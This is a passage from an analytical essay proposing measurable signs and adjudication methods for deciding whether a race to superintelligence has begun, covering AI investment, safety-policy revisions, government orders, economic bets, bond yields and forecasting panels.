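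Checking this requires evidence of what the actor did and the actor's own account of what it would have done if rivals had held back. The account is necessary because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. But it is easy to fake, since a company that wanted to skip an expensive test anyway can blame its competitors.

The definition is a little too broad, because it also covers ordinary commercial competition. Two coffee chains might both prefer to spend less on advertising, but each keeps spending because the other does. Most businesses would welcome a deal that slowed every competitor down, which is one reason competition law forbids many such deals. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects Anthropic of wanting something similar, and writes that its call to slow the "frontier" works as a moat against competitors. For a threshold, the cost or risk should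 involve safety, or the actor should say it is accepting that cost or risk for the sake of very powerful AI.

The table suggests a cut-off for each of seven signs. The first six count towards a race and the last counts against one.

| Sign | Possible cut-off | Public source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | The four largest platform companies invest more than their operations bring in, for four quarters in a row | Quarterly accounts |
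| Intervals between releases | Two leading companies each release a flagship model after giving outside testers less than two weeks | Model documentation and testers' reports |
| Stated aims | Three leading companies state in writing that they are building ASI | Company posts and filings |
| Safety commitments | Two leading companies drop a published commitment, or make it depend on rivals, and give rivals as the reason | Dated versions of safety policies |
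| State programmes | A government spends 0.1% of GDP a year on a programme whose stated aim is ASI | Budgets and orders |
| Export controls | A government restricts the export of AI models and gives a rival's progress towards ASI as the reason | Official notices |
| Talks on a slowdown | Rivals sign an agreement that limits training and lets inspectors check | The published agreement |

### Spending, releases and stated aims

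By February 2026, the four big platform companies had announced about $650bn of investment for the year (Evans, 2026, *15 February 2026*). That is roughly 2% of US GDP, compared with about 0.4% for the Apollo programme at its peak.

The size of the sum alone doesn't show a race, because the companies rent out much of this computing power, and a firm with a queue of customers will build more capacity whether or not it believes in superintelligence. Spending is stronger evidence of a race when it outpaces the money coming in, so the cut-off compares the two. A company's stated reason for spending can also be evidence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly for superintelligence was greater.

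Releases are easier to date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But companies decide what gets a new version number, so they can halve the interval between releases by releasing improvements in smaller steps. The time they allow for safety testing is a better measure, because cutting it means accepting a risk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testers' time with new models from months to days.

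On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This counts against an all-out race, but Anthropic has given up little so far, because it had released its strongest public model only three weeks earlier. A pause in releases also doesn't stop a company from training new models and using them in its own research, so release dates alone can't show whether research has slowed.

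AI companies passed the threshold for stated aims in 2025. In June, Sam Altman called OpenAI a superintelligence research company before anything else. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November. Such announcements are easy to make and help with recruiting, but they also help rule out the possibility that the companies are spending only to sell better office software.

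### A pause pledge that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

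Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

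Anthropic's policy change comes very close to the definition of racing, because the company named its rivals as a reason and explained what it would prefer if everyone acted together. The new policy lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry separately from what it will do alone. The difference between the two lists is a fair measure of how much risk the company takes because of its rivals.

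There are two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic cited not only its rivals but also the lack of agreement on federal regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the company wanted more flexible responses than a single trigger allowed. Second, readers dispute whether commitments of this kind ever meant that a company would pause even if others did not. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader noted that a 2024 essay by Karnofsky on such commitments discussed escape clauses. Another replied that Karnofsky had written of delaying development "if needed", and that it would be odd if he had meant delaying only when other groups did too, without saying so.

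OpenAI had made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With two companies, the cut-off in the table was met on 24 February 2026. If the wording had covered only commitments that companies drop, not those they make conditional, only Anthropic would have counted.

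Later events are harder to account for. OpenAI paused some training in September and Anthropic paused releases in November, so both accepted delays that a company intent only on racing would avoid. Anthropic had also revised its policy four more times by 8 July. A threshold based on commitments should therefore specify which version of each policy applies, and whether the threshold remains crossed if a company restores a commitment.

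### The order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Donald Trump signed on 29 September, mostly changes a name, though it sounds like a government announcing its entry into the race. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that aren't statutes. Hindustan Times reprints the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

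Section 3 of the order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. It includes a program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so the order is not evidence that anyone has built ASI or is close to it.

The order also does not create or fund a research programme, or set a target for what AI should be able to do. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's best systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The deadline was 28 November. The adviser must send the proposal to the president but does not have to publish it, and it would become law only if Congress passed it.

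The order does show that the administration wants to be associated with the most ambitious word available. Hindustan Times reports that the new name was meant to improve the public's view of AI, at a time when 71% of respondents to one poll wanted stricter guardrails. The White House's statement on the order, carried in Russian by 1news.az's *Белый дом*, describes a 2025 action plan as a set of measures for winning the "SI race", although the White House called it the AI race when it published the plan.

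A threshold such as "the US government officially refers to a race to superintelligence" would have counted as crossed that evening. A count of how often officials use the word would show a similar jump. A threshold based on official language therefore needs its own definition of superintelligence.

On the same day, technology leaders signed a separate accord at the White House, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (RedState, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the signatories. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and to put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The fact that direct rivals signed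 the same document is some evidence of cooperation. But none of the listed controls limits how fast a company may train more capable models, and the accord doesn't specify what standards the auditors would apply (RedState, 2026).

### State money, export controls and talk of slowing down

The largest relevant US programme is the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as bringing together national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to speed up scientific discovery with AI. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order places the US in a "decisive race". The White House puts the money announced so far at more than $5bn. That is less than 1% of what four companies planned to invest in 2026. The programme misses the spending cut-off of 0.1% of GDP, which would be about $30bn a year, and it also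 fails the criterion on aims because its stated aim is better science.

Export controls are harder to interpret. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Mowshowitz, in *AI #175*, called the episode a fiasco based on a misunderstanding and worried about the precedent of ordering a model's withdrawal on 90 minutes' notice. The White House's executive order that month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also covered the secure deployment of frontier models. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

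A government that takes the leading model off the market may fear that a rival will copy it, or may not be putting its companies' victory above all else. Because the restriction fits both explanations, the threshold requires an official reason for it. Chip controls are also ambiguous, since officials also defend them as a way to limit ordinary military uses.

Calls for a mutual slowdown are often evidence of a race, because someone who says "I would slow down if the others did" is supplying the second piece of evidence in the definition of racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Trent writes that when Amodei published the first essay in September, Altman, Musk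 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it within hours. If they meant it, the heads of four leading developers were developing AI faster than they thought wise.

An agreement that binds the rivals would be evidence against a race. Axios' *First look* describes one that the AI Futures Project proposed in July, a "verified slowdown" between the US and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. The AI Futures Project told Axios that its audience would probably not listen. Verification matters for a threshold because a promise that nobody can check would leave each side with the same reason to race as before.

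### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China is plainly competing in AI, but Rendall and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that it didn't yet appear to be racing for ASI in particular.

Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chinese developers are also close behind the leaders: Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months.

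The Chinese government appears to be planning for wider use of existing AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70% adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected ASI before 2030 and wanted to build it first would probably care less about how many factories and clinics use current AI.

Epoch AI (November 2026), in "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. This compares two sites, not national totals. It also may not show how much China wants to race. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so even a government that was desperate to race might have built the same data centre.

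China's treatment of its own best models would be more informative, because it depends less on the supply of chips. If Beijing believed that the first country to build ASI would dominate the rest, it would have a strong reason to stop Chinese companies from giving their models away. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters. But according to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

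Publicly releasing the weights of leading models is moderate evidence against a race for ASI, although companies that are behind often give models away to win users, and the government may not object until they catch up. A ban on releasing these weights, justified on strategic grounds, would be a good threshold. Outsiders would notice it within weeks because the downloads would stop.

### Why economic effects come late

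If ASI transforms the economy, official statistics will eventually show it. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates how long that might take. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the time from AGI's arrival to several later events.

| Gap, measured from the arrival of AGI | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under |
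|---|---|---|
| Diffusion gap: AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years |
| Superhuman gap: AI is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years |
| Point of no return: people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years |

Alexander bases the ten-year median for diffusion partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI has spread faster than that so far, and AI itself could help companies install it. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap.

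On these estimates, AI would usually surpass human geniuses well before it did half of office work. The diffusion gap and the gap before the point of no return have the same median, so a threshold based on jobs could easily be crossed too late to act on. Economic signs are therefore more useful for settling past disagreements than for giving warning.

### deBoer's wager

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks that predictions about AI are wildly exaggerated, offered to bet Scott Alexander that the economy would stay basically normal for three years. He made the offer in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. The stake was $5,000, with payment on 14 February 2029, according to a passage that a reader quoted on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

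deBoer chose the economy because its statistics are measurable. He argued that words such as AGI let people move the goalposts, in a passage quoted by Kling, in *AI and the Economy*. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all 17 conditions. Each must hold on the final date, and deBoer loses if even one fails.

| Area | What must be true for deBoer to win |
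|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is 18% or lower |
| | At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force |
| | No occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lost half or more of its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| | Nonfarm labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
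| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
| | Consumer price inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35% |
| | The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35% |
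| | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% |
| | The median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations has fallen by no more than 60% |
| | Graduates with a bachelor's degree earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60 |
| | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income |
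| | The top 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth |
| | Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean |

Many of the limits are very wide. Under the GDP condition, the economy would still count as normal after three years of 10% annual growth. The productivity limit is much tighter, at 20% over three years, or about 6.3% a year. Unless people worked far more hours, productivity growth would end the bet long before GDP reached its upper limit.

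deBoer explained in reply to Kling that he had struggled to find limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't breach. Unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier, during the pandemic. He is right that this is difficult, but wide limits don't solve it. A war or a financial crash could still lose him the bet, while a large change caused by AI could leave him the winner.

Kling and zeshen, the latter in *zeshen's shortform*, both noticed that the job-category condition is the weak point. The BLS sorts jobs into 22 major civilian groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. If each category had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2% with 22 categories and 55% with 800. DeBoer could lose the bet because of interpreters and translators alone,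 an occupation one Manifold user singled out.

In late February 2026, traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning the bet. They could have given those odds while thinking each condition very likely to hold, because 17 independent conditions that each have a 97% chance of holding will all hold only 60% of the time. Kling also put deBoer's chances at about 60%, yet he rejected deBoer's scepticism and expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years. Since a believer in transformative AI could take deBoer's side, the bet tests how fast AI changes the economy and provides little evidence about whether ASI is near.

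According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer on 18 February, Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten, and the bet remained unsettled. deBoer saw the longer period as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

Given his published estimates, Alexander could turn down the three-year version of the bet without having exaggerated his views. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which would be around 30% by February 2029, and a 25% chance of a diffusion gap of under three years. If the two are independent, he should think it less than 8% likely that AI will be doing half of knowledge work when the bet ends. Smaller changes could still have won him the money.

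A group of economists, AI researchers and others wrote a simpler bet in August. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) depends only on whether real US GDP per head will grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. It measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that growth will reach 15%, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20%. It could win only after AI had transformed the economy, so as a warning this threshold would also come late.

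### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets could give an earlier signal, because prices depend on what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. Borrowers would have to offer them a higher return to attract their savings, so real rates should rise whether investors hope for ASI or fear it.

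A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the expectation of ASI would raise bond yields. Suppose investors think ASI has probability p of arriving before a bond matures in T years, and that the repayment would then be worth nothing to them. They will pay only 1 − p times as much for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of ASI before the bond matures | Rise in yield, 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
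|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Thirty-year bonds are a poor indicator because even a 20% chance of ASI would raise their yield by less than a percentage point, and a rise that small could easily have other causes. Five-year bonds are much more sensitive. The US Treasury publishes yields on inflation-protected bonds every trading day, and in 2025 the five-year yield was about 1–2%. Even if the yield would have been zero without any prospect of ASI, a yield of 2% corresponds to less than a 10% chance of ASI within five years.

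In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct reaction by studying bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell after the releases. Under the model, yields would have risen if the releases had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. Both pieces of evidence predate METR's estimate and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so they show what investors believed at the time of the studies. A check of this sign now should start from the Treasury's latest figures.

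Share prices are harder to interpret. Evans described how investors in February 2026 sold one sector after another because they feared AI would disrupt it, while also worrying that spending on AI wouldn't pay off. These fears suggest different things about AI's prospects, and investors could have either one without expecting ASI.

Using interest rates is also open to good objections. People may save more if they expect AI to take their jobs, or if they think only shareholders will do well after ASI arrives, and this would push rates down. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up, even if they expect only a profitable business. Investors may also be wrong, and someone who knows better can't easily correct them, because nobody could use the winnings from a bet that the world will end.

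Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect ASI soon, and much weaker evidence that it isn't coming. They are still useful for the part of the claim about what is obvious, since they reflect the beliefs of many people with money at stake. A possible cut-off is a five-year real yield above 5%. The parties should average the yield over at least three months, because real yields can jump for reasons unrelated to AI. In the autumn of 2008, for example, they jumped when frightened investors sold inflation-protected bonds to raise cash.

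## Deciding who rules that the threshold has been crossed

Whether an imminent race to superintelligence is obvious depends on who is judging. It could be obvious to the staff of a leading AI company and seem absurd to most voters. Even a threshold that doesn't use the word "obvious" needs someone to read the evidence and announce a verdict. The possible judges are the public, AI researchers, a named person, a standing panel, the parties to the dispute, and an AI model.

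A judge is needed unless everyone will recognise when the threshold has been crossed. The best-known argument that they won't is almost ten years old.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made that argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People didn't want to look panicky, so they all tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

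Yudkowsky points out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave the building when an alarm rings. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs of AGI approaching, but none clear enough to serve as a fire alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. People can also dispute what a milestone shows, since a computer that wins at chess may only show that chess was easier than they thought. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, or when their work stopped feeling difficult, but by then it would be too late for a warning.

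Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One piece, *The Lemoine Effect*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology justifies the alarm, everyone has learned to ignore it. *Will there be warning shots?* adds that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, so there will never be "expert consensus" on what any single observation means. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, similarly calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because it comes before anything terrible has happened, a doubter can always call it a minor bug.

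Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a rival view that people will understand the danger better, and win more public support for dealing with it, once AI is closer to being dangerous.

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay noticed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that people could perhaps train themselves to respond to some fairly arbitrary advance in AI. This seems to be the best reply to Yudkowsky, and it is also a good argument for a threshold. Somebody chose how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and told everybody what the noise would mean. By Yudkowsky's own account, a fire alarm works without being reliable evidence of fire, so a threshold might work even if, as he objects, no sign short of AGI is known to come two, five or ten years before it.

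### What 2026 did to the argument

People have spoken much more boldly about AI than Yudkowsky expected. He thought it might become socially acceptable to say AGI was perhaps ten years off only very soon before the end, once the signs were blatant. Instead, forecasters openly discuss the chance of superintelligence within a year, and the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. The computer scientist Newport reports in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that several Anthropic employees said online that the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years.

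That announcement got enormous attention, much as one would hope for an alarm, but Newport responded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. Even people who accepted METR's November estimate also disagreed about how close superintelligence was. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right that people would still disagree, although he seems to have been wrong that they would be too embarrassed to speak.

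Even the second half of that verdict is provisional. If superintelligence is thirty years away, the doubters of 2026 are right, and their doubts are no evidence that people fail to recognise an emergency. These doubters also follow AI closely and write about it, so their reactions show little about what the wider public thinks.

### Asking a large group

Polling the public is a sensible way to settle a forecast about politics, because governments respond to voters, but a poor way to judge how close superintelligence is. AI researchers know more, but Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most researchers aren't among them. For example, METR based its estimate on three unreleased models that hardly anyone outside Anthropic had seen.

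The result of a poll can also depend heavily on its wording. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. When others were asked about every *occupation* instead, the forecast was 121 years. A reader explained that the second group had just given dates for increasingly difficult occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to be consistent.

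The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, found an even larger effect in 2023. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

The design of the questionnaire could therefore determine whether a threshold such as "half of AI researchers say that superintelligence is less than three years away" is met. The parties would have to agree on the whole questionnaire in advance, including the questions that come before the one the threshold depends on.

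### Nick Bostrom as the judge

The simplest arrangement is to name one person to decide. FRI did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) spent four months forecasting catastrophes. For one question, they estimated how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers.

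| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

With this wording, forecasters don't have to agree on a definition of AGI, and an email to Bostrom could resolve the question. But they must guess what his standard is, whether he will change it, and whether he will be willing to answer. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs until then should name a successor to him or include a rule for choosing one.

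The forecasters' answers suggest that they didn't treat Bostrom's opinion as equivalent to the arrival of AGI. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the roughly 21% they had given to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Taken literally, these forecasts mean they thought he might well affirm AGI decades before AI met FRI's definition.

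Some of the gap may have other causes. About 78 superforecasters answered the later survey, compared with around 30 for the Bostrom question, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy. Still, ChatGPT's release during the survey period should have raised their estimates of AGI, if it had any effect.

### A panel with a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at stake

A panel's ruling depends less on one person's quirks than a single judge's does. For a few months, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement under which a panel's ruling on whether AGI had been achieved would have been worth billions of dollars.

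Some of Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI were to change once OpenAI reached AGI. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Willison's (2026) history of the clause also describes a test based on $100bn of profit. That test would have been easier to check, but a company can make $100bn without AGI.

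On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would "be verified by an independent expert panel" (TechRadar, *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*). Under the terms described in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whatever the panel decided.

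Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's payments are 20% of its revenue, so $2bn of every $10bn it earned in a year depended on the panel. The announcement named no panel members and gave no voting rule or definition of AGI. The panel also couldn't act until OpenAI made a declaration. That rule was reasonable in the contract, because OpenAI stood to gain from a verdict, but it would be a bad rule for a public warning, because a company that feared regulation could prevent a ruling by not making a declaration.

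In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it hadn't changed. Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would make the payments through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead.

The panel's power over the payments had lasted six months. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since the new deal also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. But they chose a date and a cap over a ruling on AGI, even though both could afford good lawyers and had a strong interest in a clear answer. Parties to a bet can probably expect trouble if they ask a panel to rule on AGI without defining it.

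### Votes that looked like probabilities

FRI has its own standing panel, LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In June 2025, LEAP began surveying the same group of experts repeatedly about AI. It gave them three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

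On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. FRI first reported the 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario. Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. On average, she expects 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, to choose "rapid". Dev is certain that progress will be moderate and that 24% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid. Both answer 24%, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

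Clara's best answer also depends on how FRI scores it. If the penalty is the square of her error, she should give the average, 24%. If the penalty is the size of her error, she should give the median, 10%, because she thinks the lower share is much more likely. FRI used squared errors, but few people work this out during a long survey. At least one of the panel's forecasters later admitted to misreading the question.

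The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports the result as a forecast that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI's researchers defended the question itself. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could be impossible to score, whereas anyone can count votes. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member, and think that even a member who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what everyone else will say. They pointed out that the report's main findings rested on many other questions.

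These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't justify leaving out other questions. One critic suggested also asking for the probability of each scenario, which would have distinguished Clara from Dev with only one more question.

The other main complaint was that even the slow scenario was fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and can produce songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Panellists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose, and the description may have made faster progress seem normal. FRI replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, that more options would tire people, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

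A year later, both sides have a point. The programming achievements look unambitious now that METR has measured 50% time horizons of about 12 hours, but the robotics achievements still look demanding. When a scenario combines easy and hard achievements, each panellist has to decide which ones matter most, so the vote partly measures that choice.

### Guessing what the others will guess

LEAP's panellists are predicting a vote they expect to take part in. For questions that won't resolve for decades, FRI's 2022 tournament used a related method, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. The method works if everyone expects that group to be honest and well informed, because their best guess at its answer is then their own honest estimate.

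Paying panellists for getting close to the panel's average can fail if they expect each other to be cautious. Suppose ten panellists each privately think there is a 70% chance that a race has begun, but last year, before the latest evidence, the panel's published average was 30%. If each expects the others to repeat last year's number, all ten write 30% to match this year's average. They all get paid, and the published figure gives them no reason to answer differently next year.

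A milder version of the same habit still causes delay. If each panellist gives the midpoint between their own view and the last published average, the panel publishes 50% this year, 60% next year and 65% the year after. The panel therefore reaches a 60% threshold a year late, even though every member's own estimate was above 60% from the start.

This is the smoke-filled room problem again, except that the panellists are watching each other's numbers. Sempere (2023) warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasts of other groups' forecasts add "layers of indirection". The simplest fix is to have panellists report their own beliefs, for the same fee whatever they say, and leave any forecasting of the vote to outsiders.

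### Councils, the parties themselves and AI models

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list that Nuño Sempere also worked on, proposed a "resolution council", a group that would give its best estimate when no official source could settle a question. One such question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, so the council would have to investigate and make judgement calls.

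A council could also rule on things that nobody has bothered to test, such as whether an existing model could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* if someone spent a week setting it up. Such a ruling would have helped resolve Metaculus' question about weakly general AI.

The list also includes a question that a council couldn't usefully answer, which is how much risk of extinction comes from the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power. A council could give a number, but it wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters it was judging. For a race threshold, a council could rule on whether a company has doubled its pace of research or cut its safety testing, because investigators can find out. It shouldn't rule on whether superintelligence is imminent, because the threshold was supposed to replace that question.

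The parties to a bet can also rule on it themselves. This costs nothing and can work well, as it did when Barnett and Besiroglu conceded before anyone had shown that their criteria were met. But each had only a modest sum at stake and a reputation for honesty to protect. A government or an AI company with billions to lose would be less likely to concede early, so the parties should name an outside judge to rule if they disagree.

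An AI model could rule on the threshold quickly and cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write forecasting questions and resolve them. This approach suits questions with a public answer, such as whether a company changed its safety policy before a certain date.

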